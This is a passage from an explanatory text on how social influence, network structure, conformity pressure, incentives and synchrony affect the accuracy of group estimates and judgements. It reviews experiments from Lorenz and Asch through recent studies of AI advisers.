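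When students saw other people's answers, the diversity of their estimates fell sharply, but their collective error did not fall significantly. Lorenz and colleagues call this the *social influence effect*, one of three effects they found. Among students who saw no one else's answers, diversity and error both stayed almost the same.

The *range reduction effect* occurs when seeing one another's answers leaves the truth nearer the edge of a group's range of answers, or outside it. Lorenz and colleagues ranked each group's 12 answers by size and gave the group six points if the truth lay between the middle two, five if it lay one place further out, and so on down to zero if it lay outside the range. Groups whose members saw one another's answers scored about one point lower than groups whose members did not.

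In the *confidence effect*, students who saw the others' answers became surer of their own. They rated their certainty from 1 to 6 after their first and last answers, and their ratings rose more than in the control condition.

A range of guesses can become misleading even when the average stays the same. The three people from earlier guessed 80, 110 and 130 when the truth was 100. If each moves halfway to their average of 106.7 three times in a row, they end up at 103.3, 107.1 and 109.6. The range no longer includes the truth, but an outsider who sees only these final answers might well conclude that the truth is between 103 and 110.

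"Undermine" is a strong word for these results, because the group's average did not get worse. Lorenz and colleagues say in a footnote that the collective error even fell slightly, especially when students saw the average. They attribute this to the figure they displayed. The arithmetic mean was usually well above most of the guesses, and the typical guess was too low, so students who moved some way towards the displayed figure also moved towards the truth. (Going all the way to a mean like those in the table would have carried them far past it.)

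### Better individuals, same crowd

Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, reanalysed the data and pointed out that the students' individual answers had moved closer to the truth, which also earned them more money.

Rauhut (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, wrote for the Zurich team that this was expected. By the diversity prediction theorem, if diversity falls and the collective error stays the same, average individual error must fall. Rauhut was more concerned about an outside decision-maker who consults a team of experts who have already seen one another's answers. The truth may be at the edge of the experts' range or outside it, but because they are confident and their answers still differ a little, the decision-maker assumes that it lies somewhere in between. Rauhut calls this "collective tunnel vision".

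Farrell and Rauhut are both right, but their conclusions apply to different people. A student who wants a good answer benefits from seeing what the others said. An adviser who needs only the average was no worse off in this experiment when the students saw one another's answers. But anyone who uses the spread of the answers to judge how far off the average might be is misled. The students had some reason to be more confident, since each of them was on average closer to the truth, but it would be a mistake to treat their agreement as 12 separate confirmations.

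Paying people for their own accuracy gives them a reason to copy, because the group's average is usually better than their own guess. Bazazi (2019) rewarded people either for their own performance or for their group's. Seeing the others' answers made the crowd less wise, to a degree that depended on the incentives. It seems to matter less whether people see every answer or only the average. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021) compared the two in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* and found similar improvements in accuracy.

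### Repeated averaging and influence

Everyone in a Zurich session saw the same information. In most organisations people hear from only a few others, and some people have a much larger audience than the rest. The usual model of this comes from the statistician Morris DeGroot, who published it in 1974. Each person starts with her own estimate and then revises it repeatedly. In the version that most of the experiments below rely on,

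new estimate = α × own estimate + (1 − α) × average of the estimates she sees

where α is the weight she gives herself. DeGroot showed that under mild conditions everyone eventually arrives at the same figure, which is a weighted average of the first estimates. A person's weight in it is her influence. It depends on how many people listen to her, how closely they listen and how much influence those listeners have themselves. Stubbornness adds to it, because a person who moves less leaves more of her own first estimate in the result.

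If our three guessers listen to one another equally, each has a weight of one third and the average stays at 106.7. Suppose instead that the person who guessed 130 is the boss. She doesn't revise, and the other two move halfway to her figure, to 105 and 120. The average of the three rises to 118.3. Half of each employee's new answer comes from the boss's guess, so her guess now has a weight of two thirds in the average and theirs have one sixth each.

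The collective error rises from 44 to 336, but the average individual error falls slightly, from 467 to 442, because the error of the person who guessed 80 falls by more than the error of the person who guessed 110 rises. But if the two employees move halfway to the boss again, the average individual error rises to 610, and if they keep doing this, everyone ends up at 130.

### Networks of forty people

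Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, tested how a network's structure affects a crowd's estimates. They recruited 1,360 people online and assigned most of them at random to networks of 40. In the decentralised networks, each person was connected to four others. The centralised networks were stars, with one person in the middle connected to the other 39, who had no connection to one another. A control group revised their estimates without seeing anyone else's.

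People estimated quantities such as the calories in a meal, the number of candies in a jar or the percentage of people in a crowd wearing hats. They first answered alone, then twice saw the average answer of the people they were connected to and revised their own. Nobody knew the shape of the network, so the task looked the same to everyone. More accurate answers earned more money.

In the decentralised networks, the standard deviation of the answers fell by 43%, which agrees with the Zurich result. But the error of the average also fell, from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations, and it fell in 12 of the 13 networks. Becker's (2018) doctoral thesis, which has the same title and includes the study, gives the reductions as 10% for the error of the mean, 12% for the error of the median and 23% for the error of the individual members. The algebra would lead us to expect the largest reduction for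 the members.

When most guesses are low and a few are very high, the median is usually too low and the mean lies above it. If people then move towards the mean, the median rises, often towards the truth.

The improvement in the mean needs a different explanation, because the model predicts that the mean won't move if everyone has the same number of connections and gives their own estimate the same weight. Becker and colleagues found that people whose first answers were further off revised them more, with a correlation of 0.41 between first error and size of revision. Part of this is automatic, because someone whose estimate is far from everyone else's will move further even if they give others' estimates no more weight than anyone else does. But that can't explain why the mean improved. The more accurate people must also have given their own estimates more weight, and so had more influence.

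*Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* (Madirolas and de Polavieja, 2015) had already reported the same pattern in the Zurich data and proposed using people's resistance to influence to improve collective estimates. Becker argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect the model's predicted improvement in the average. If so, the results of the two experiments conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them.

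In the star networks, by contrast, the group's average was about as likely to get worse as to get better overall. It improved when the central person's first answer was on the same side of the average as the truth, and got worse when that answer was on the other side.

In the model, the person at the centre of a star network has a large influence on the group's average. If all 40 people give their own answers a weight of one half, then after one revision the central person's first answer has a weight of one half in the average, and each of the other 39 has a weight of 1/78. If their errors were initially independent, the average of the 40 is then about as accurate as the average of four independent people. Becker and colleagues chose the central person at random, but a real group may have put someone in the centre because she knows more or because she talks more.

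These results concern numerical estimates, and Becker warns that they may not apply to yes-or-no questions. Two wrong votes can't combine into a right answer the way two wrong numbers can average to one. On yes-or-no questions, confident people also tend to be more accurate only when the majority is already right, so exchanging opinions may strengthen a mistaken majority.

### When a central person helps

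Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation the key network property for the wisdom of crowds. It is natural to conclude from this that groups should avoid it. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, argue that this depends on the first estimates. In their model, the group's final estimate is a mixture:

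final estimate = ω × the central person's first estimate + (1 − ω) × the average of all first estimates

When ω is zero, everyone has an equal say, and when it is one, the central person decides alone. All members are equally likely to be the central person.

Suppose the truth is 100, nine people guess 90 and the tenth guesses 1,000. Their average is 181. If the central person is one of the nine and ω is one half, so that her guess and the average count equally, the final estimate is 135.5, which is much closer to the truth. A central person helps here because one huge guess has raised the average far above the truth, and she probably didn't make that guess.

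Almaatouq and colleagues confirmed this mathematically for several skewed distributions and then simulated groups of 50. With the kind of skew common in real guesses, a central person made the group more likely to be close to the truth when guesses were widely scattered or generally too high, but equal influence was better when guesses were close together and too low.

They also reanalysed four earlier experiments with 2,885 participants, including those of Lorenz and colleagues and Becker and colleagues. For each task, they calculated whether a skewed curve or a bell curve fitted the first estimates better. Groups with more centralised influence had smaller errors after revising on tasks where the skewed curve fitted better, which was most of them, while groups with less centralised influence had smaller errors on the rest.

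This is an exception to the case against centralisation, but a narrower one than it first appears. The model counts only how often the centralised group is closer to the truth than a group with equal influence, not how much closer. In the example with ten people, the centralised group is closer nine times out of ten. The tenth time, the central person is the one who guessed 1,000, and the final estimate is 590.5. Averaged over all ten possibilities, the centralised group misses by 81, the same as with equal influence. Almaatouq and colleagues note that the results can change with the measure of success.

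An organiser who has all the first estimates can protect against extreme guesses better by taking the median or geometric mean than by relying on a central person. For the ten guesses, the median is 90 and the geometric mean is about 115, and neither requires anyone to have more influence than anyone else. A central person is useful protection mainly in groups where nobody collects the estimates and people move towards the averages they hear.

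In their reanalysis, Almaatouq and colleagues also assume that interaction makes any group more centralised, because some members will turn out to be more talkative, persuasive or stubborn. This is plausible, but it means they inferred much of the centralisation in their data rather than measuring it.

### Who has influence, and whether they deserve it

Pilgrim and Becker derive a formula that makes sense of these conflicting results. In the DeGroot model,

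shift of the average = spread of first estimates × inequality of influence × correlation between influence and first estimates

The spread is the standard deviation of the first estimates. The inequality of influence, their measure of centralisation, is the standard deviation of people's weights divided by the mean weight. For the boss and her two employees, the three factors are 20.55, 0.707 and 0.803. Multiplied together, they give 11.67, the rise from 106.7 to 118.3.

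In Zurich everyone saw the same information, so influence was fairly equal and the average was unlikely to move much. In Becker and colleagues' decentralised networks, influence differed only because some people were more stubborn, and these people tended to be accurate, so the average moved a little in the right direction. In the star networks, influence was extremely unequal and the central person's guess was a matter of luck, so the average could move a long way in either direction. When a few enormous guesses have pulled the average far above the truth, most people's guesses are below the average, so a central person chosen at random will probably pull it back down.

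Pilgrim and Becker split the correlation into two parts, *calibration* and *herding*. Calibration is the tendency of more accurate people to have more influence. Herding, which they define more narrowly than the rest of this literature does, is the tendency of people close to the group's average to have more influence. They separate the two because the average is often fairly accurate, which makes the people near it fairly accurate too. Giving those people more weight does little to move the average. It moves towards the truth only if influential people are more accurate than their closeness to the average would explain, and away from the truth if they are less accurate than that.

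Even good calibration can go too far. In our example, the most accurate person guessed 110, but the group's average of 106.7 is closer to the truth. If she keeps her guess and the other two move halfway to the average, the average rises to 107.2, which is further from the truth. A group that defers completely to its best member loses the benefit of averaging.

All of these results are mathematical. Pilgrim and Becker could not test the split because they could not tell from the six experiments they reanalysed how much influence each person had, but they could test whether individuals improved. In decentralised exchanges of numbers and in free discussions, people who revised their estimates were more likely to improve than to get worse, even in trials where the group's average got worse. But in star networks, when the average got worse, people who revised did no better than chance.

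Even the best-informed people can gain from seeing the rest of the group's estimates. Pilgrim and Becker judged each person's skill by her answers to other questions, and found that even the most accurate quarter were more likely to improve than not. The theory explains why. If an expert is typically off by 5, the rest of the group's average is typically off by 10 and their errors are independent, the expert does best to give her own estimate a weight of 80% and the group's 20%. Her typical error then falls from 5 to about 4.5. Her error also falls with any other weight on her own estimate between 60% and 100%, but it rises if that weight is below 60%.

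Most of these experiments used few questions. In *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, Simoiu and colleagues collected more than 500,000 answers from nearly 2,000 people across many subjects, and varied what participants could see of other people's answers. Social influence sometimes led to herding and made the crowd's answers worse, but not in general. This is consistent with the effect depending on the first estimates and on who has influence.

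### When like-minded people share evidence

The people in DeGroot's model exchange conclusions and average them mechanically. Perhaps they would do better if they exchanged evidence and reasoned about it correctly. Stein, Cruz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Free information disrupts even Bayesian crowds* by simulating 100 people who want to know which of two statements, A or B, is true. The true statement is A. Each person starts with one clue and knows how reliable it is. The average clue is right 59% of the time, so a large minority begin by believing B.

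They then meet in pairs, and one passes her best clues to the other, who updates her own belief by Bayes' rule. Someone who is 80% sure of A passes on mostly clues for A and some for B. Nobody lies or withholds evidence to win an argument. Stein and colleagues varied how many clues a person could pass on at a meeting and the strength of *homophily*, the tendency to meet people with similar beliefs.

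When people met at random and could share many clues, everyone came to believe A. When they could share many clues but mostly met like-minded people, they split into two camps, each sure of its own answer, and this was the least accurate outcome. When they could share only a few clues per meeting, the results were moderate whoever they met. Limiting sharing therefore helped when people mostly met like-minded others, especially those who had started out wrong.

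This example shows how the camps form. Suppose each of the 100 clues has a 59% chance of being right, and 59 of them favour A. Anyone who saw them all would be 99.9% sure of A. But someone who has seen only ten clues, all for B, will be 97% sure of B, and under the simulation's rule she'll pass on almost only clues for B.

Even under the worst conditions, sharing left the population better informed on average than it had been at the start, so the paper's title is more alarming than its result. Free exchange was harmful only in that the same people could have learned more by sharing less or by meeting a wider range of others.

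The simulated people also reason imperfectly, because they calculate correctly with each clue but treat the clues as if nobody had selected them. A person who meets only believers in B should expect to hear mostly clues for B, whatever the truth is, and should discount them. This resembles the mistake of Eyster and Rabin's naive observers, who forget that the people ahead of them were also watching others. Real people may well make it too, but we can't learn from the simulation how often. Stein and colleagues describe their work as a thought experiment, and they cite experiments in which the wisdom of crowds survived when people exchanged estimates only within like-minded groups.

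### Errors that everyone sees

In *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition*, Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when messages between people contain mistakes. They put 600 online participants in groups of four, and each group estimated the temperature of an imaginary room 25 times. Before every estimate, participants saw a thermometer that always showed the true temperature, but the experimenters had told them it might be unreliable. From the second round on, they also saw one another's previous estimates.

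In some groups, people saw these estimates unchanged. In others, the experimenters added random errors of up to five degrees in one of two ways. Under *comprehension noise*, each reader saw a different error, as when one person mishears a figure that the others hear correctly. Under *production noise*, all readers saw the same error, as when someone mistypes a figure in a shared document.

The errors were the same size in both conditions, but groups with production noise agreed on a wrong temperature in 21.7% of rounds, compared with 10.0% for groups with comprehension noise. A group counted as agreeing if its estimates were on average within five degrees of the group's mean, and as wrong if that mean was at least five degrees off. Participants followed their peers almost equally closely in both conditions, giving the others' estimates a weight of about 0.5.

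The difference came from correlated errors. In a group of four, each person reads three estimates, which makes 12 readings. Comprehension noise adds a separate error to each reading, and these errors largely cancel across the group. Production noise adds only four errors, each read by three people, so the variance of the group's average error is three times as large with production noise. The same arithmetic underlies the formula for correlated judges, but here the correlation comes from the channel through which people learn one another's views.

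Groups whose messages arrived unchanged were in between, with 16.2% of rounds spent in wrong agreement, and the difference between them and the groups with production noise was not statistically reliable. The experiment is therefore good evidence that shared errors do more harm than private ones, and weak evidence that shared errors do more harm than none. Some private noise may even be useful. Participants paid less and less attention to their peers over time when messages arrived unchanged, but went on responding to them when messages were noisy, and groups with comprehension noise were the most likely to abandon a wrong agreement once they were in one. (Salahshour and colleagues also gave the task to GPT language models. These became less confident when messages were noisy, but production noise did not mislead them as it misled people.)

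Many of the groups guessed too low before anyone had seen a message. The true temperature could be anything from 50 to 250, with no unit given, and the first estimates were 14 to 18 degrees too low on average. Salahshour and colleagues suggest that people guessed low because high readings seemed implausible for a room. Most people erred in the same direction, so seeing the others' estimates gave them little reason to doubt their own. People also gave more weight to their peers in the groups where this shared bias was larger.

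The bias of a group's first average predicted its members' later errors better than their own first bias did. This comparison slightly exaggerates the group's importance, because each member's own guess is part of the average. When Salahshour and colleagues averaged only the other three members' guesses, the bias of that average predicted a member's later errors about as well as her own first bias did. A person's error many rounds later still depended substantially on what three strangers had believed before they met her, even though she saw the correct answer on her screen in every round.

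## Why people agree in public with what they privately doubt

The volunteers who estimated the temperature of a room were strangers with nothing to gain from agreeing, so they presumably followed one another because they believed what they read. In a meeting or a classroom, people may also go along with a view they don't believe because disagreeing aloud is uncomfortable. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch looked for this kind of conformity by giving students a task they could hardly get wrong alone. Many gave a wrong answer after everyone else had given it, but it is harder to establish how many of them had changed their minds.

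### Asch's lines

In *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, Asch (1956) tested 123 male students at three American colleges. Each joined a group of seven to nine others for what he thought was an experiment on eyesight. The experimenter showed them one line beside three others, and everyone said aloud in turn which of the three was the same length as the first. The two wrong lines differed in length from the first by at least three quarters of an inch.

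The other students were all working for Asch. On 6 of the 18 trials they answered correctly, and on the other 12 they all gave the same wrong answer. The real participant sat in the second-to-last seat, so he heard nearly everyone else before he spoke. The other students didn't argue with him, stare or act surprised.

A control group of 37 students, who wrote down their answers without knowing anyone else's, made errors 0.7% of the time. Students who faced the wrong majority made errors 36.8% of the time. This is a share of answers, though people often quote it as a share of students. The students themselves differed enormously:

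| Times a student gave in, out of 12 | Number of students | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 24% |
| 1 to 3 | 35 | 28% |
| 4 to 6 | 20 | 16% |
| 7 to 11 | 33 | 27% |
| 12 | 6 | 5% |

The median student gave in to the majority three times out of twelve. Only 39 of the 123 students gave in more than half the time, and they made two thirds of all the errors. Most students therefore resisted more often than they gave in. Three quarters gave in at least once, and 95% defied the majority at least once. In a survey of textbooks described in the magazine The Psychologist, sixteen mentioned the first figure and none mentioned the second.

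The pressure to conform did not build up over time. More than half of the students who ever gave in had done so by the group's second wrong answer, and few who held out at first gave in later. When Asch tripled the number of wrong answers from the group to 36 for another 19 students, their error rate was 37.6%, almost the same as before.

Increasing the size of the majority had little further effect beyond three people. In further experiments Asch (1955) described in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, students made errors 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three. After that the rate stayed between 31% and 37%, even with 15 opponents. If students had treated each answer as separate evidence, 15 opponents should have been far more persuasive than three. Perhaps they suspected, as several said, that the later speakers were copying the first, or perhaps three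 people are enough to make disagreement embarrassing.

### What the students said afterwards

Asch interviewed every student straight after the experiment. He asked 54 of them whether the others had made them doubt their own accuracy, and 70% said yes. Even among students who had given in no more than twice, 45% admitted they had been tempted to answer as the others did, compared with 85% of those who had given in more often.

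Students gave in to the group for different reasons. Some concluded that they must be wrong. One who gave in eight times described himself as "Visually sure I was right, judged that I certainly was wrong", because seven normal people disagreed with him. Others remained sure that the group was wrong and hid their opinion to avoid looking foolish or peculiar. A few insisted that they had always reported what they saw. Asch doubted that the lines had looked different to them and thought they had more likely become confused while judging. When he showed students the same lines again after the experiment, they all judged them correctly, and some were astonished at what they had said 20 minutes earlier.

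The same wrong answer could therefore come from informational influence in one student and normative influence in another. We cannot tell from the interviews how common each was, because the students did not report their own conformity accurately. Asch asked 58 of them how often they had answered against their own first choice. Those who had done so at least ten times often remembered only one or two occasions, and the average student's estimate was four too low. Asch attributed most of this to embarrassment.

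Some of the independent students also said something other than what they believed. They had come to think the majority was probably right, but felt obliged to report what they saw. Such people help a group because they still report their own evidence, which the later members of an information cascade fail to pass on.

### Replications in other places

In 1996 Rod Bond and Peter Smith combined 133 studies from 17 countries that used Asch's task. Conformity was higher in collectivist countries than in individualist ones, and in the United States it had declined since the 1950s. The 44 closest replications had an average error rate of 25%, below Asch's own 36.8%. The comparison between cultures is based on limited data, since 116 of the 133 studies took place in the United States or Europe, according to Adetula, Adetula and colleagues in *Conformity*. Later results don't clearly support the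 cultural difference either. Takano and Sogon found an error rate of 25% among Japanese students, while FORRT's *Studies of independence and conformity*, an entry in an atlas of replications, gives a rate of 35.4% for Bosnia and Herzegovina.

Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 210 students in Bern. Each sat with five helpers, who gave the wrong answer on six of ten trials. Students who earned nothing for accuracy erred on 33% of these trials, though the rate varied from 10% on one set of lines to 47% on another. Students who earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer erred 25% of the time.

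The same students then answered five political questions aloud, after the helpers had all said yes or all said no. This table gives the share of students who said yes:

| Question | Helpers said yes | Helpers said no |
|---|---|---|
| More power for the federal government? | 27% | 3% |
| More power for trade unions? | 72% | 29% |
| More power for the employers' association? | 44% | 6% |
| More liberties for citizens? | 81% | 33% |
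| More freedom for companies? | 46% | 8% |

The average gap between the two columns is 38 percentage points, which Franzen and Mader call a conformity rate of 38%. This measures something different from the 33% for lines, though they find the two figures astonishingly close. People who judge lines alone make almost no errors, so the 33% is the effect of pressure in one direction. The political gap adds the effect of pressure towards yes to the effect of pressure towards no, so the average effect in either direction is only 19 points. That is still a lot for five strangers who gave no reasons. The students may have had no firm opinion on some of these questions, and nobody asked them again in private, so some may have changed their minds rather than just their public answers.

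Most participants in this research have been students. For *The Limits of Conformity*, presented in 2026, Franzen and Wöhner recruited 201 people from the general population of Bern and found conformity almost as strong as among students. Conformity was weaker when the political statements were more extreme, and stronger when the helpers were well dressed and had prestigious jobs than when they wore simple clothes and had humble jobs. People may have thought that high-status strangers knew more about politics, or may have wanted their approval more.

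### Answering in secret

If people conform only to avoid disapproval, they should stop when nobody can see their answers. Asch tested this with 14 students. The experimenter told each one that he had arrived too late to answer aloud but could sit with the group and write his answers down. These students heard the majority give the same wrong answers as in the original experiment, but they made errors only 12.5% of the time, about a third of the rate among students who answered aloud.

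Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, introduced the distinction between normative and informational influence and ran a larger test of it. Some students sat with three helpers and answered aloud. Others sat behind partitions and answered by pressing a button, while lights on a panel showed what they believed were three other people's answers. Some wrote down their own judgement before they learned anyone else's. The others were wrong 24 times in all, half of them when the lines were in view and half after the experimenter had taken them away. This table gives the average number of errors out of 24:

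| What students did before they learned the others' answers | Face to face | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote nothing | 7.1 | 5.9 |
| Wrote their answer on an unsigned sheet, later thrown away | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Wrote their answer on a signed sheet for the experimenter | 2.5 | 1.4 |

Among Deutsch and Gerard's students who wrote nothing first, anonymity removed only a sixth of the errors, whereas written answers had removed two thirds in Asch's experiment. Both experiments probably understate the effect of real secrecy, because many of Deutsch and Gerard's students did not realise that nobody could identify their answers, and nearly all of Asch's assumed that he would compare theirs with the majority's. Each of these conditions had only 13 or 14 people, too few to show whether most of the conformity in Asch's experiment was public agreement without private belief. The results do show that some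 of it was, and the remaining errors suggest that some students came to doubt what they saw.

Writing an answer down first reduced conformity far more than anonymity did. Deutsch and Gerard explained this as a wish to be consistent with oneself. People who have to write an answer may also look at the lines properly before the others can confuse them. Many of Asch's students said they had started to decide before the first person spoke, and he believed this helped them stay independent.

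### What a secret ballot can recover

A group's options for dealing with conformity depend greatly on whether people have changed their minds or only their answers. The 101 voters from earlier are each right 60% of the time on their own and follow an opinion leader three times in ten. When they vote openly, their majority is right about 62% of the time.

If group members follow the leader only in what they say, a secret ballot raises the majority's chance of being right from 62% to 98%, because their private judgements are intact. But if the leader has persuaded them, they will vote the same way in secret, and the chance will stay at 62%. To recover their original judgements, the group would need a record of what members thought beforehand. It could also ask members for the evidence behind their first opinions, if they still remember it, or consult people who have not heard the leader.

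In a real discussion, people who hide their doubts can also mislead their listeners. Suppose the second speaker at a meeting agrees with the first out of politeness. The third speaker thinks two people have reached the same conclusion, and sincerely changes her mind. Normative influence on the second speaker has led to informational influence on the third. A secret ballot at the end of the meeting won't recover the third speaker's original opinion, though it will reveal what the second really thinks.

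A group can measure how much doubt its members are hiding by voting openly and then secretly. If the results differ, some people were not saying what they believed. If the results are the same, the members may have agreed from the start or persuaded one another, and the group cannot tell which from the votes alone.

### A majority of machines

People have little reason to fear the disapproval of a computer program. If they still follow a majority of programs, it is most likely because they treat the programs' agreement as evidence. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested this in *More Isn't Always Better* with people recruited online in Japan. In their first experiment, 260 people each judged 50 short profiles. Depending on their group, they predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed dater would want to see a partner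 again.

Participants answered alone, read the advice of one, three or five AIs, and then answered again. Each AI was a simple prediction program that was right in exactly 35 of the 50 cases, and a language model put its reasons into words. Participants were right 64% of the time before they saw any advice.

The next table covers people who had three advisers and started with the right answer, when most of the advisers were wrong. It gives how often they kept their answer:

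| Task | All three AIs were wrong | Two of the three were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

When a panel of AIs unanimously disagreed with people who had the correct answer, those people changed their answer more often than not. Unanimous panels were also better than split ones at correcting mistakes. People who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one 54% to 90% of the time when all three AIs were right, and 31% to 46% of the time when only two were. Advice from three AIs led to more accurate final answers than advice from one AI on two of the three tasks, but advice from five was not reliably better than advice from one.

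Participants reported little pressure. They rated how pushy the AIs seemed on a scale from 0 to 6, and the average ratings were all between 1.1 and 1.6. A few said they felt they had to go along with the majority, but others described something closer to counting votes. In a second experiment, giving the AIs a more human manner made them seem more useful on some tasks but did not increase conformity on average.

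The effect of unanimity is hard to measure exactly here, because the AIs agreed on some profiles and disagreed on others. A profile that misled all three AIs was probably misleading to people too, so those who started with the right answer may have been less sure of it and more willing to give it up.

The experiment shows that a non-human majority can change people's answers, but it had no human panel for comparison, so it doesn't show whether a human majority would change them more. Tsuchiya and Baba cite earlier research in which people conformed less to robots and virtual characters than to humans on simple perceptual tasks, while robots had more influence on uncertain ones. We would expect this if machines exert informational influence but little normative influence. People who accept a program's prediction about a stranger's income might not accept its judgement of which of two lines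 is longer.

### Paying people to be right

Paying people for correct answers can reduce conformity or increase it. In Bern, a franc for each correct answer reduced it, but other experiments that Franzen and Mader review found the opposite. Bhanot and Williamson showed 391 people the most popular answer to each of 60 trivia questions, and people agreed with it more often when correct answers earned more. Baron and colleagues asked people to identify figures they had briefly seen. Payment cut conformity by about half when the task was easy and increased it when the task was hard.

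Franzen and Mader call this evidence inconclusive, partly because some of the samples were small. Most of it can be explained, however, by whether the individual or the group is likelier to be right. Payment makes accuracy more important than approval. Someone who can plainly see which line is longer earns more by ignoring the others, while someone guessing at a trivia question earns more by following them. Payment should therefore weaken normative influence but strengthen informational influence, and so increase copying on the questions where a group most needs its members' separate judgements.

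Bazazi and colleagues' estimation experiment fits this, because people conformed more when paid for their own accuracy than when paid for the group's performance.

Deutsch and Gerard's results appear to contradict this. They told one set of anonymous students that the five best of twenty groups would win theatre tickets. These students averaged 12.5 errors out of 24, about twice as many as anonymous students with no prize, and seven of the 15 said they had felt an obligation to the others.

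The two rewards differed, though. An average can improve when one person's error offsets another's, so a group that earns money for a good average has a reason to welcome unusual answers. Deutsch and Gerard's groups lost a point for every wrong answer a member gave, so copying a mistake could only hurt them. Their students conformed anyway, perhaps because the prize turned three strangers into teammates. A collective reward can make disagreement feel disloyal even when it would help the team.

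### When careers depend on looking competent

Professionals often earn more by seeming good at their jobs than by being right on any one occasion. In 1990 the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein showed how this can lead a manager to copy a decision that she privately doubts. In their model, managers are either skilled or unskilled and don't know which they are. Skilled managers receive useful information, which tends to be the same for all of them, while unskilled managers receive only noise.

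Suppose half of all managers are skilled and all the skilled ones get the same signal about an investment, which is right 80% of the time. Each unskilled manager's signal is a coin toss. Two managers decide one after the other, and their employers later learn who was right. If the employers assume that both followed their own signals, they can calculate the chance that the second manager is skilled:

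| | First manager was right | First manager was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Second manager was right | 65% | 53% |
| Second manager was wrong | 13% | 46% |

The second manager's reputation, which started at 50%, barely suffers if both managers are wrong but is ruined if only the second is. Skilled managers all see the same thing, so when two managers disagree, at least one of them must be unskilled, and the one who turned out to be wrong is more likely to be.

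Now suppose the second manager's signal conflicts with the first manager's choice. The two signals are equally good, so each choice is equally likely to be right. Her reputation will average 56% if she copies and 33% if she follows her own signal. She should copy even if she has further private evidence for her own view, unless she is at least 88% sure of it.

Employers may realise that she is copying. Her agreement then reveals nothing about her, and her reputation stays at 50%, but that is still better than the 33% she can expect if they take disagreement as a sign that she followed her own signal. Copying can therefore persist even when everyone understands what is going on. (Economists like to quote Keynes here, who wrote that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". In this example it is slightly worse.)

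Reputational herding depends on skilled people making the same mistakes. If their errors were independent, employers would judge a manager only on whether she was right, and copying an earlier manager would do nothing for her reputation. Reputational herding is therefore most plausible in professions where the best people share training, data and methods. In an information cascade, the follower believes that the crowd is probably right, whereas a manager protecting her reputation may follow the crowd even if she thinks it is probably wrong.

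### Rewarding people who are right when most are wrong

Richard Mann and Dirk Helbing (2017) looked for a reward that would preserve useful differences between people. In their model, an outcome depends on many factors, and each person can study only one. If people earn money whenever they are right, they all study the most informative factor and so make the same errors. Dividing a prize among everyone who is right, somewhat as a betting market does, still leaves too much herding.

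Suppose a new product's success depends on its price, which counts for three points, and on four lesser features, which count for one point each. Each of the five is equally likely to be good or bad, and the product succeeds if the good points outnumber the bad. A forecaster who studies only the price is right 94% of the time, and one who studies only a lesser feature is right 56% of the time. If forecasters earn money for being right, they all study the price, so a thousand of them together are still right only 94% of the time.

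The crowd would do better if some people studied the less informative features. If between a third and a half of the forecasters study the price and the rest split evenly among the other four features, the majority is right every time.

Mann and Helbing propose paying only those who are right when most people are wrong. As long as more than half of the forecasters study the price, the majority is wrong whenever all four lesser features point the opposite way from the price. Only people who studied one of those features then earn anything, so others have a reason to study them too. If too few people study the price, the majority makes different mistakes, and studying the price pays better again. The reward pushes the crowd towards the mixture of features studied that makes it most accurate.

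This scheme would be awkward to use in practice because someone has to find out the truth eventually, and the better the scheme works, the less often anyone earns anything. People could also profit by saying the opposite of what they expected most others to say. The model rules this out by assuming that everyone reports honestly on the factor they studied. But it explains why paying each person for accuracy can fail even when nobody sees anyone else's answer, because a forecaster who repeats what everyone else already knows may be right nearly every time and still add nothing to the group's judgement.

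## What moving in step does to a group's judgement

Deutsch and Gerard's students made about twice as many errors when a shared prize turned strangers into a team. Armies, choirs and congregations have long made people feel like a team by having them march, sing or chant together. *Synchrony* means moving, speaking or showing bodily rhythms in time with others, whereas in mimicry one person copies another after a short delay. If synchrony makes people care more about their group, it may also make them less willing to contradict the group.

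### How experimenters put people in step

In one of the most cited experiments (Wiltermuth and Heath, 2009), groups of three students walked around a campus with an experimenter, either in step or normally. Wiltermuth and Heath also had people wave cups while singing the Canadian national anthem, and other researchers have had people tap to a metronome, chant words or rock in chairs. *How Moving Together Binds Us Together* (Cross, Turgeon and Atherton, 2019) describes dozens of these experiments, most of which took each participant only a few minutes.

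The results depend on what the comparison group does. If people who march together cooperate more than people who sit still, the exercise may be responsible. If they cooperate more than people who chant different words over one another, the reason may be that the chanting annoyed the second group. A stricter comparison has people move in alternation, one stepping with the left foot as the other steps with the right, so that they are just as coordinated but are not doing the same thing at the same moment.

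People who move in step usually also share the goal of doing so. In *Let's Dance Together*, Reddish, Fischer and Bulbulia (2013) tried to separate the effects of the two. In one of their experiments, people who stepped on pedals in time cooperated more afterwards only if they had been trying to keep time with one another. When each person just followed a metronome, synchrony made no significant difference.

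### More liking, and a problem with the experimenters

Rennung and Göritz, in *Prosocial Consequences of Interpersonal Synchrony* (2016), combined 60 experiments. On average, synchrony raised friendly attitudes and behaviour by 0.48 standard deviations, which would put about 68% of the synchronised people above the average of the comparison group. The effect was similar for attitudes such as liking and trust (0.49) and for behaviour such as cooperating and helping (0.45). Rennung and Göritz also counted conformity as friendly behaviour because it often benefits the group, but it may harm a group that needs its members' separate judgements.

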